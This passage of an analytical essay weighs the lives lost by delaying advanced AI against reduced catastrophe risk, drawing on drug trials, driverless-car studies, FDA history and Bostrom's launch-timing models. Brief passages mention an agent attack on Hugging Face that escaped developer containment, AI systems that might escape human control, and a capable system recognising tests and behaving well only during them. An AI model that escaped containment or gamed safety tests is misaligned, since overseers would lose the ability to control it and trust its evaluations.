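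Long trials do not by themselves reduce the number of lives lost by delaying AI. If every drug spends seven and a half years in trials, a drug that researchers discover a year later still reaches patients a year later. Trials postpone the benefit with or without the constraint, so they don't change the eventual loss from the constraint.

Suppose instead that trials are in short supply, with hospitals and regulators able to test 100 drugs a year and companies already having 300 waiting. A year without new discoveries would then do patients little harm at first, because hospitals could keep testing the existing candidates. The harm would be greater if the missing drugs were so much better that they would have been tested first. Osteoporosis suggests that some promising drugs already fail to reach patients because nobody will pay for the trials, and a pause in AI would not change that.

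But AI might help remove the shortage. Teslo mentions software that finds suitable patients, and AI that identifies biological markers so that researchers can judge a drug without waiting for fractures or deaths. She thinks institutions would still determine how fast progress is made. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as such a marker for osteoporosis, and she blames scattered data, poor funding and slow regulation. If she is right, a government that paused AI could change the rules for trials to make up for some of the lives lost.

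The same distinction applies to poor countries. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. Poverty and living conditions explain part of the gap, but part must come from existing treatments not reaching the people who need them. More discoveries would save those people only if they led to treatments that were cheaper or easier to deliver.

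Suppose a new drug would prevent 1 million deaths a year in rich countries as soon as it is discovered, and 2 million a year in poor countries starting fifteen years later. If poor countries always get drugs fifteen years late, delaying the discovery by a year would result in 3 million more deaths, 1 million in rich countries during that year and 2 million in poor countries fifteen years later. If poor countries must first build enough clinics, and will get the drug when they finish in the 2040s even if the discovery is a year late, the delay would result in only the 1 million deaths in rich countries.

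### Which constraints delay medicine

A training pause that exempts medical AI, as MIRI proposes, would not have to stop work like Insilico's, which used specialised models to generate molecules. Scientists could also keep learning to use existing general models. But the pause would stop the training of new general models, which Amodei's forecast depends on. The number of lives lost to a training pause therefore depends heavily on whether the great medical advances will come from general or specialised systems.

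The following invented figures show how far apart reasonable assumptions can be for a one-year training pause.

| What drives medical progress | Share of deaths AI could prevent | Chance that it would | Delay to the benefit | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly general AI | 80% | 50% | 1 year | 24.8 million |
| General and specialised AI | 30% | 50% | 6 months | 4.7 million |
| Mostly trials and clinics | 10% | 50% | 1 month | 260,000 |

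The largest estimate is almost a hundred times the smallest, even though the pause lasts a year in every row. Published evidence on AI-designed drugs fits the lower two rows better, but it comes from weaker AI than the top row describes.

If a release test took six weeks and delayed all later progress by the same amount, the figure in the top row would fall to about 2.9 million. If the company kept training its next model during the test and released that one on time, patients would lose only six weeks of any benefit the tested model could have added. Restricting access to dangerous biological capabilities might cause even fewer deaths, provided vetting is quick.

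Specialised AI could also reduce the number of deaths caused by later delays to AGI. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting fifty years for safer AGI would then expose people to about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. A constraint that protects medical AI could therefore save people who would otherwise die while waiting for AGI.

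### Longer exposure to other dangers

Advanced AI might also save lives by helping people avoid wars or defend themselves against new biological weapons, and a delay would postpone that help. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 1 million expected deaths a year. If AI would halve that risk, a one-year delay would add 500,000 expected deaths to those caused by slower medical progress. Forethought cautions that natural extinction risks are small, so progress can do little to reduce them, and that progress seems to be creating larger risks of its own. This argument for speed is therefore strongest for dangers that people create.

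AI may add to those dangers before it reduces them. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war, so he wants any pause after such systems exist to be short. A pause that begins before then would delay the new dangers as well as the defences. By this reasoning it should cause fewer deaths, although people would be exposed for longer to the misuse of today's AI.

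## Cases where the deaths on both sides were counted

People have faced the same choice with other technologies, between releasing them early and waiting until they are safer, and for a few of these researchers have estimated the deaths each choice would cause. Some of the best figures are for driverless cars, because governments record road deaths and the cars can be compared with human drivers.

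### How safe a driverless car should be before release

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared three rules for selling driverless cars. One lets companies sell them as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The others make companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

The researchers used a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. As they explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the model does not predict how the technology will develop. Users supply the assumptions, such as how quickly driverless cars spread and improve, whether they lead people to travel more, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought. A much simplified version shows how the main factors combine:

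Lives saved in a year = road deaths without driverless cars × driverless share of miles × how much safer they are

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 10% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save 370 lives a year. If they covered 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. The first cars would therefore save few lives, and the case for selling them early depends on the lives saved later. Starting early means most cars become driverless sooner, and it may also make the cars safer sooner, because data from the miles they drive improves their software.

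RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths here, even though buyers adopt the safer cars faster. In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before anyone could buy one under the stricter rule.

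Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in every scenario over 30 years and in nearly every scenario over 15 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). The difference nearly disappeared only when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

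That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in all 500 scenarios the cars are safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale, so each mile they take over is a gain from the start. Planetizen's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality* suggests the cars might also create new dangers or more traffic, which could change the result. If the cars were 10% safer per mile but led their owners to travel 15% further, those owners would have 3.5% more crashes (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035).

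Someone would also have to establish that a car really is 10% safer. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Mozes (2017) in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, called the analysis "deeply speculative" and pointed out that experts had not agreed how to measure the safety of these cars. Kalra acknowledged the same gap. She also worried that a crash caused by a fairly safe car could set off a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the best threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than human and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a driverless-car company at the time, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the study.)

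### What driverless taxis have shown since

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes crash figures that partly test RAND's assumptions. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel in the five urban areas covered. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance, or about 3 instead of 58. It also estimates 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, a difference of 841. The estimated reduction in serious crashes has been fairly stable, at 92% in an earlier Waymo update and 94% in its June 2026 report, which covered 220 million miles. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, including one in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles.

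The comparison group is every human driver of a passenger vehicle in the same counties, on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which matters because the human rate of serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures show an improvement on current driving but don't show whether the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the taxis travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

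The record also provides little evidence about deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths amount to a little over one for every 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet could have caused none by luck, but a fall from 58 serious crashes to 3 is far too large to explain that way.

These results partly support RAND's argument and partly weaken it. Waymo's cars became much safer than human drivers even though their total distance in the five areas is less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive each year. This is evidence against the assumption that self-driving cars must be widely used before they can become very safe, at least on mapped city streets. But because the fleet is so small, it has prevented only about 55 serious crashes. If the cars would be equally safe elsewhere, a faster rollout would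 prevent many injuries and deaths caused by human drivers.

### The two errors in approving drugs

A drug regulator can approve a drug that harms people or hold back one that would have saved lives. Thalidomide is the standard example of the first error. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* recounts that it went on sale in Germany in 1957, marketed as an unusually safe sedative, and that companies sold it in more than 40 countries before doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it, and that caution prevented harm. In 1962 Congress tightened the law, requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

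Beta blockers, which lower the risk of death after a heart attack, are the usual example of the second error. According to Econlib, Europeans could get them in 1967 but Americans could not until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. Critics estimated that the drugs would save at least 10,000 lives a year, which implies 90,000 deaths over nine years. The Daily Signal dates the first approval to 1981, when the FDA said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year, and concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting. Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, counts only a three-year gap between British and American approval and estimates about 30,000 deaths.

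All these figures come from critics of the FDA, and each is a yearly benefit multiplied by the length of a delay. That method works only if doctors would have used the drug for the same patients as soon as they could prescribe it. Britain first approved propranolol, an early beta blocker, for irregular heartbeat, chest pain and high blood pressure. Researchers still had to show that such drugs kept people alive after a heart attack, so some of the deaths would probably have happened even without the delay. The critics are also judging the delay in hindsight, and it would have saved lives if the fear of tumours had been correct.

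A fair judgment of the FDA therefore has to cover all its decisions, including the drugs it was right to keep back. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, observe that there is no agreed method for evaluating the agency, although it demands strict evidence from everyone else. They propose one and apply it to a reform that Congress began in 1992, which charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, report that the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and that the United States no longer clearly lagged behind other countries. Estimates of the FDA's harm from the beta-blocker years should not be applied to the agency today.

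Viscusi and Zeckhauser also give a simple way to express how much worse one error seems than the other. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. Someone who counts a death caused by the drug as *w* times as bad as a death the drug could have prevented will accept it if:

i > w × r

If *w* is 1.5, a drug with a 15% chance of saving the patient and a 10% chance of killing her breaks even. If *w* is 1, the drug is clearly worth taking. They favour 1 because it gives the patient the best chance of staying alive, and they think the FDA acts as if *w* were higher.

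They add that regulators should be more willing to approve a drug whose risks are uncertain, because doctors can learn from its use. For example, two equally effective drugs might each treat 1,000 patients a year. One is known to kill 2% of them. The other is equally likely to kill nobody or to kill 4%, and a year of use will show which. Over two years, the first drug kills 40 people. The second kills 20 on average in its first year, the same as the first drug. In the second year, doctors keep using it if it proved harmless and switch to the first drug if it didn't, so average deaths fall to 10, for a two-year total of 30.

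Regulators do withdraw drugs in this way. Of 548 drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 16 later came off the market and 45 received the agency's most serious warning.

### The ISIS-2 heart-attack trial

Rules about research can delay treatments too. The 1980s ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on about 17,200 heart-attack patients in 16 countries. British doctors could enrol a patient after mentioning that the treatment was part of research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word consent form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients, and the United States, with a much larger population, recruited about 400. The investigators blamed the consent rules for the difference.

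The treatments worked so well that a late result could have cost many lives. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out an estimate by Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, two critics of the rules:

19,633 eligible American patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months' delay × 75% uptake ≈ 6,600 deaths

They give 6,538; the difference is due to rounding. The 5.6% is the difference between the death rates of treated and untreated patients. The uptake is the extra share of eligible patients who received the treatment after the trial.

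The eight months is the weakest number because nobody observed it. It is how much sooner the trial would have finished recruiting if the United States had recruited 177 patients a month, as Britain did, rather than 12. If Americans had joined at the British rate per head of population, recruitment would have finished 20 months sooner, and the estimate would rise to about 16,500. The investigators assumed six months, which would lower the estimate to about 4,900.

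Hunter objects that researchers ought to ask for consent whether or not a regulator makes them, so at least some of the delay comes from treating patients properly and not from regulation. He also argues that ISIS-2 is unrepresentative, because delaying a trial of a treatment that turns out not to work causes no deaths. And he thinks it is misleading to follow a single project, because researchers waiting for approval get on with other work.

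To see how far this last objection goes, suppose a team plans two trials that need a year's work each, and an ethics committee holds up the first for two months. If the team spends those months on the second trial, the first finishes after 14 months instead of 12, but the second still finishes after 24. The delay affects only the patients waiting for the first treatment, who wait two months longer. The objection therefore works well against claims about committees' paperwork, but less well for ISIS-2, where the trial was already running and the delay came from enrolling patients slowly. The objection about consent is harder to answer. The deaths still count, but they might be a consequence of protecting a right that most people want patients to have.

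Whitney and Schneider say that a full analysis would also count the lives regulation saves. Hunter concedes that the evidence for those benefits is weak and indirect. A study of ethics committees' letters found that most of the harms the committees caught were fairly minor. According to Astral Codex Ten, Whitney argues in a later book that the stricter American system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. If that is even roughly right, the rules need a justification other than saving lives, such as respect for the people in the trials.

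### Two research pauses that left no count

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. They worried about giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment.

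Nobody can show that this pause saved a life. Researchers later relaxed the rules as they came to think the danger was smaller than they had feared, though they could not have known that in 1974. The pause also seems to have caused few deaths. Human insulin, the first medicine made with the technique, reached American patients in 1982. Even if the pause delayed it by the full seven months, people with diabetes had insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime.

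The second pause was on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities so that scientists can study them. In October 2014 the United States government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It halted about 20 projects, then let roughly half of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such work before funding it. Laboratories that did not depend on US government funding could continue this work throughout.

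The pause's main benefit would have been preventing an accident, which leaves no trace. Suppose it stopped ten projects for three years, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. The pause would then have saved 3,000 lives in expectation. If the chance was one in 10 million, it would have saved 30. Either way, the world would almost certainly have looked the same in 2017 without the pause. Any harm it did is just as hard to detect, because nobody knows whether the experiments it stopped would have led to a better vaccine.

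### Victims with names and victims in statistics

In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Newspapers around the world printed her name, and Uber suspended its tests on public roads. About a hundred people a day die on American roads on average, and most of their deaths are not known outside their own towns. Driverless cars might have saved some of these people, but nobody can identify which ones.

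Herzberg was an identifiable victim. The victims of a delay are usually statistical, meaning that researchers can estimate how many there are but cannot name them. A person harmed by thalidomide can point to the drug, but the widow of a man who died of a heart attack in 1970 cannot know whether a beta blocker would have saved him. She may never have heard of beta blockers, and she is unlikely to complain to a regulator that they were unavailable.

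Pandolfi quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that he could find no case in which Congress had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals had been too frequent to count. Even an official who cares equally about deaths from approved drugs and deaths from delayed ones has reason to be cautious about approval, because only the former are likely to end her career.

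People also hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Suppose driverless cars would cause 90 deaths where human drivers would cause 100. Someone who thinks a death caused by a machine is 1.2 times as bad would count the 90 as 108 and reject the cars. If the cars were 90% safer than human drivers, they would cause only 10 deaths, and rejecting them would require counting each death as more than ten times as bad. A small extra weight on deaths caused by machines can therefore justify rejecting cars that are slightly safer than human drivers, but not cars that are much safer.

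The difference might be justified because causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or because the victim never agreed to the risk. Whether victims have names is a poor reason, because when a regulator decides, nobody knows yet who will take the dangerous drug or step in front of the car. Identifiable victims are still useful as evidence, since investigators can find out why a particular car failed to stop and its maker can correct the fault in every other car. And if Kalra is right about backlash, even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths should sometimes wait for a safer car.

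### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

In each of these cases except gain-of-function research, a mistake was likely to do only limited harm before someone noticed. Cars kill people one crash at a time. Thalidomide harmed children in many countries, but almost everyone survived, and people could still take it off the market. A faulty software update could affect thousands of driverless cars at once, but their operator could still stop the fleet.

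An AI catastrophe might not allow such a correction. In the example of the two drugs, the uncertain one saves lives overall because doctors can switch after a bad first year. If a bad version of the drug killed everyone, including the doctors, nobody would be left to learn from it and switch. The argument for releasing an imperfect product and improving it later is therefore much stronger for an AI system that reads X-rays than for one that might escape human control.

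A rule that allows release once a product is 10% safer than the alternative also could not be applied to superintelligence, because there are no past cases to measure it against.

But people could recover from some failures of frontier AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, and investigators could study how the agents had carried it out. Developers can learn from such incidents, as carmakers learn from crashes, if weaker systems fail in similar ways to stronger ones.

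## Weighing risk against delay for people now alive

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in catastrophe probability at which the lives a constraint saves equal the lives it costs:

Break-even risk reduction = lives lost to the delay ÷ people alive

If advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would result in 62 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive today. The delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 40% of deaths, a cut of 0.3 points would be enough.

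Counting every death equally is reasonable if AI would let everyone live for centuries, because an 80-year-old who dies during the delay and a child killed by AI both miss a very long life. It is less reasonable if AI would extend lives only modestly. If each person who dies during the delay would have gained ten years, and the average victim of a catastrophe loses forty, then counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the break-even cut from 0.75 points to about 0.19.

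In an online exchange about pausing AI, one participant would accept about 0.1% extra existential risk to avoid a year's delay. That figure allowed for the chance that a war or political upheaval during the delay would leave AI in worse hands. Without that allowance, and giving weight to future generations, that participant would accept only 0.002%. The other participant thought most people's values implied something closer to 1%, but mainly doubted that pausing would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount.

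That doubt matters more than the difference between 0.1% and 1%. The first participant thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk is 10%, halving it would cut it by one point for each year of delay, which passes the 0.75-point test. If the pause would lower the risk by only 0.1 points, the reduction is 0.02 points a year, which fails even at the first participant's rate of exchange. The two could therefore agree about values and still disagree about the pause, because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts.

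A longer pause must also reduce risk by more to be justified. In a related exchange, someone supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk, and that AI could have prevented all 68 million deaths in each of those years. On those assumptions, the pause would save an expected 82 million lives and lose 680 million.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom measures the same trade-off in years of life. He adopts a person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

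Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People who faced that risk every year would live for about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

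(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, *x* must be below one third.

| Remaining life expectancy after success | Highest risk at which launching raises the average |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 20% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 80 years | 50% |
| 100 years | 60% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

The limit rises if life after a successful launch would also be better. In the 60-year case, if each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, people would gain from a launch at any risk below two thirds.

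Most constraints delay AI without forbidding it forever, so the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching is little help in judging them. A launch at 50% risk may be better than no launch but much worse than a launch at 10% risk a few years later.

### The best time to launch

In Bostrom's timing model, people face a constant yearly death rate *m₀* before the launch and a lower rate *m₁* after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion each year, from *p₀* today to *p₀e^(−rt)* after *t* years. (If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − g).) The expected number of years a person has left, if the launch comes after *t* years, is:

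E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the product of the chance of being alive at the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/m₁, the life expectancy after success.

At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer neither adds nor removes expected years, so the slope of E(t) is zero:

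e^(−m₀t) × [1 − m₀/m₁ + p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt)/m₁] = 0

The factor in front can't be zero, so the bracket must be. Multiplying the bracket by m₁ and rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Solving for *t* then gives the best wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best wait is zero.

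Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1/40 before advanced AI is launched (m₀) and 1/1,400 afterwards (m₁). If the risk of catastrophe from launching starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year (r = 0.223), the best wait is about 3.2 years, which cuts the risk to 9.8%. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,169. If the risk falls by only 5% a year, waiting helps only while the risk is above 32%. People should therefore launch immediately if it starts at 20%, but wait about 8.8 years if it starts at 50%.

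In this model, waiting for safety takes too long for most people now alive. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its remaining level each year, it would take 76 years to reach 1%, and about 85% of them would die first. Life expectancy for people now alive would be about 240 years, compared with 774 if the launch came after 8.8 years. The earlier launch would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone, which seems far too high to accept.

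The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If the risk falls by 2% a year, each year of waiting loses more lives than the extra safety saves. If it falls by 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile, but researchers remove most of the danger within two years. At 10% a year, each year of waiting still brings a useful gain, and it takes many years to remove most of the danger.

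Despite one reader's worry, counting only people now alive would not postpone the launch for ever, because the launch rule does not depend on the starting risk. If the calculation gives a three-year wait today and the risk falls as expected, it will give a two-year wait next year.

Binder (2021), in an earlier model that Bostrom summarises, asked when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to keep humanity from extinction. His rule is to wait until the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If AI risk falls by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, then under his rule, the time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 1%. Replacing that 0.1% with 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for each individual's yearly chance of dying, raises the acceptable risk to about 19%. Someone who cares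 only about people now alive will therefore accept far more danger from AI, because an individual's yearly risk of death is much higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

But an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years. It would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom uses it because a constant 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years, but in reality most people have a low risk of death now and a high one later. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, the recommended wait of 3.2 years becomes about 8.5 years, and the risk at launch is 3%. In the case where the recommendation was to launch immediately (a risk of 20%, falling by 5% a year), it becomes a wait of about ten years. These waits are slightly too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the correction still turns some recommendations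 for speed into recommendations for a substantial delay.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom extends the model in several ways. His equations, with his original death rates, give the following waits for two of the cases above.

| | 20% risk, falling 20% a year | 50% risk, falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.2 years | 8.8 years |
| With a 3% yearly discount | 3.7 years | 15.3 years |
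| Also making life after success twice as good | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Also giving extra years diminishing value | 2.7 years | 9.1 years |

Discounting, which gives benefits less weight the later they come, usually favours waiting. At 3% a year, the centuries that follow a successful launch lose most of their value, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy, keep much of theirs.

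The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better. If it would be ten times as good, the best wait in the first case is about 3.1 years without discounting but about four months with a 3% discount, because an impatient person dislikes postponing such a large improvement. Making the future even better would hardly change the date, because people who already have almost everything to gain from the launch care mainly about being alive when it happens and surviving it.

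Extra years have diminishing value if ten more years matter less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure in health economics research. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. Similarly, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, which lowers the limit in the now-or-never test from 97% to about 93%.

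This is a fairly mild form of caution. Someone who would refuse the bet even with a 90% chance of winning is more cautious than a power of 0.74 implies, so the waits in the last row are too short for that person.

### Waiting before AGI or after it

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone can deploy AGI and any pause between then and deployment. During that pause, he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then several years at the pre-pause pace. After that, he expects progress to be very slow because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

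Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, and researchers reduce it at a rate of 90% a year for six months and 5% a year after that. The best pause lasts six months and lowers the risk to about 6.3%. Another year would lower it by only about 0.3 points. At today's death rate, the six-month pause would cause at most 31 million deaths, while cutting the risk by nearly 14 points would save more than a billion lives in expectation.

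In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after AGI becomes available lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of them, people would also gain from reaching AGI sooner, because safety improves more slowly before AGI exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This reasoning favours conditions on release over an early pause in training.

The conclusion depends on that early burst of progress, and evidence for it can only come from weaker systems. It also requires developers to contain the system while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face. If a system can cause a catastrophe before release, some of the risk arises during the period meant to reduce it, and an earlier pause becomes more valuable.

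Tests can also make a pause more efficient. In Bostrom's testing model, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it is first built. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely, so the average is 50%. Developers test the system each time their work has lowered its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its actual risk.

A single test, run immediately, can change the estimate of a system's risk. A system with a 1% risk passes 99 times in 100, while one with a 99% risk passes once in 100. A pass therefore makes the safer possibilities more likely, and the average risk falls from 50% to about 20%. A second pass would lower it to about 12%. If the system fails the first test instead, the average risk rises to about 80%.

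With such tests, the best plan has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that this plan does better than any pause of fixed length, provided whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on a failure. He also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. If a capable system can recognise a test and behave well during it, as Häggström fears, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

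### Priority for people who cannot wait

A delay that is good for the average person can be terrible for someone who is ill. A person roughly breaks even if the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by as much as their own chance of dying during it. By American figures for 2019, a 25-year-old man had about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, or roughly 0.2% a year, so a one-year delay is good for him if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A patient with a 30% chance of dying within the year would need a cut of about 30 points.

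Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable.

A delay can be harder to justify if benefits to badly off people deserve extra weight, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Suppose the lives of people who would die during a one-year delay count double, and AI would have saved them all. To break even, the delay would then have to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.75. A one-point cut would be enough if everyone counted equally, but not with this extra weight.

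The case for speed is strongest for people who are dying. For the poor, it depends on when the benefits reach them. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, which by itself would suggest that they can wait longer, but he says this only narrows the gap. If new medicines took fifteen years to reach poor countries, however, many sick people there would die whether or not AI arrived a year earlier, while a catastrophe would kill them as quickly as anyone else. Giving priority to the poor would then add less urgency than giving priority to the sick in countries that would get the medicines first.

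People also disagree about who counts as badly off. Someone might say that a 75-year-old is fortunate to have lived so long and a child is not. Bostrom imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks that having lived fewer years so far does not give the 10-year-old a stronger claim. It seems better to compare how long people will live in total, or how long they have left. If we compare years left, the old are badly off and deserve priority.

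On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy adds little. This view makes AGI less valuable, since much of its benefit is supposed to come from very long lives. It also gives priority to the young, who could lose most of their seventy years in a catastrophe. If half the people who die in a typical year are over seventy, ignoring their deaths would roughly halve the break-even cut. The cut would fall further if each remaining death were weighted by the years lost before seventy, because a person who dies at 65 loses five and a 10-year-old loses sixty.

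Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but he rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the pain, illness and loneliness that often come with it, all of which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, even in poor health, but it doesn't show that a ninth decade matters as much as a third. Many people who want to live to 90 would still save a child before themselves. His objection doesn't rule out a moderate version of the view, on which later years count for less but still count, and that version supports a somewhat longer wait.

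### Whether the models approve of a 97% risk

Some readers have taken the now-or-never test to mean that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable. One of them illustrated this with a bargain in which 97% of people are killed for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, yet almost everyone would regard the bargain as monstrous. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, so his test treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than this bargain.

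He has replied that the test shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also distinguishes killing people in a lottery from allowing a technology to develop, and notes that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives. These replies answer the claim that he endorses a 97% risk, but the discomfort with averages remains, since launching at a 32% risk is still optimal in his timing model if safety research is slow.

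In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that some results recommend an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research is almost useless, lowering the risk by less than about 0.06% of its value each year. Under that assumption, people who refuse to launch will die anyway, and a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth more on average than 40 years. Someone who rejects the recommendation should question either the use of averages or the assumption that research achieves almost nothing.

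### What people want besides a long life

Häggström also objects to counting only people now alive. Bostrom states this limit and leaves the impersonal view for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely what one moral view implies. Häggström worries that policymakers will use the results anyway, and he criticises the paper for ignoring consent.

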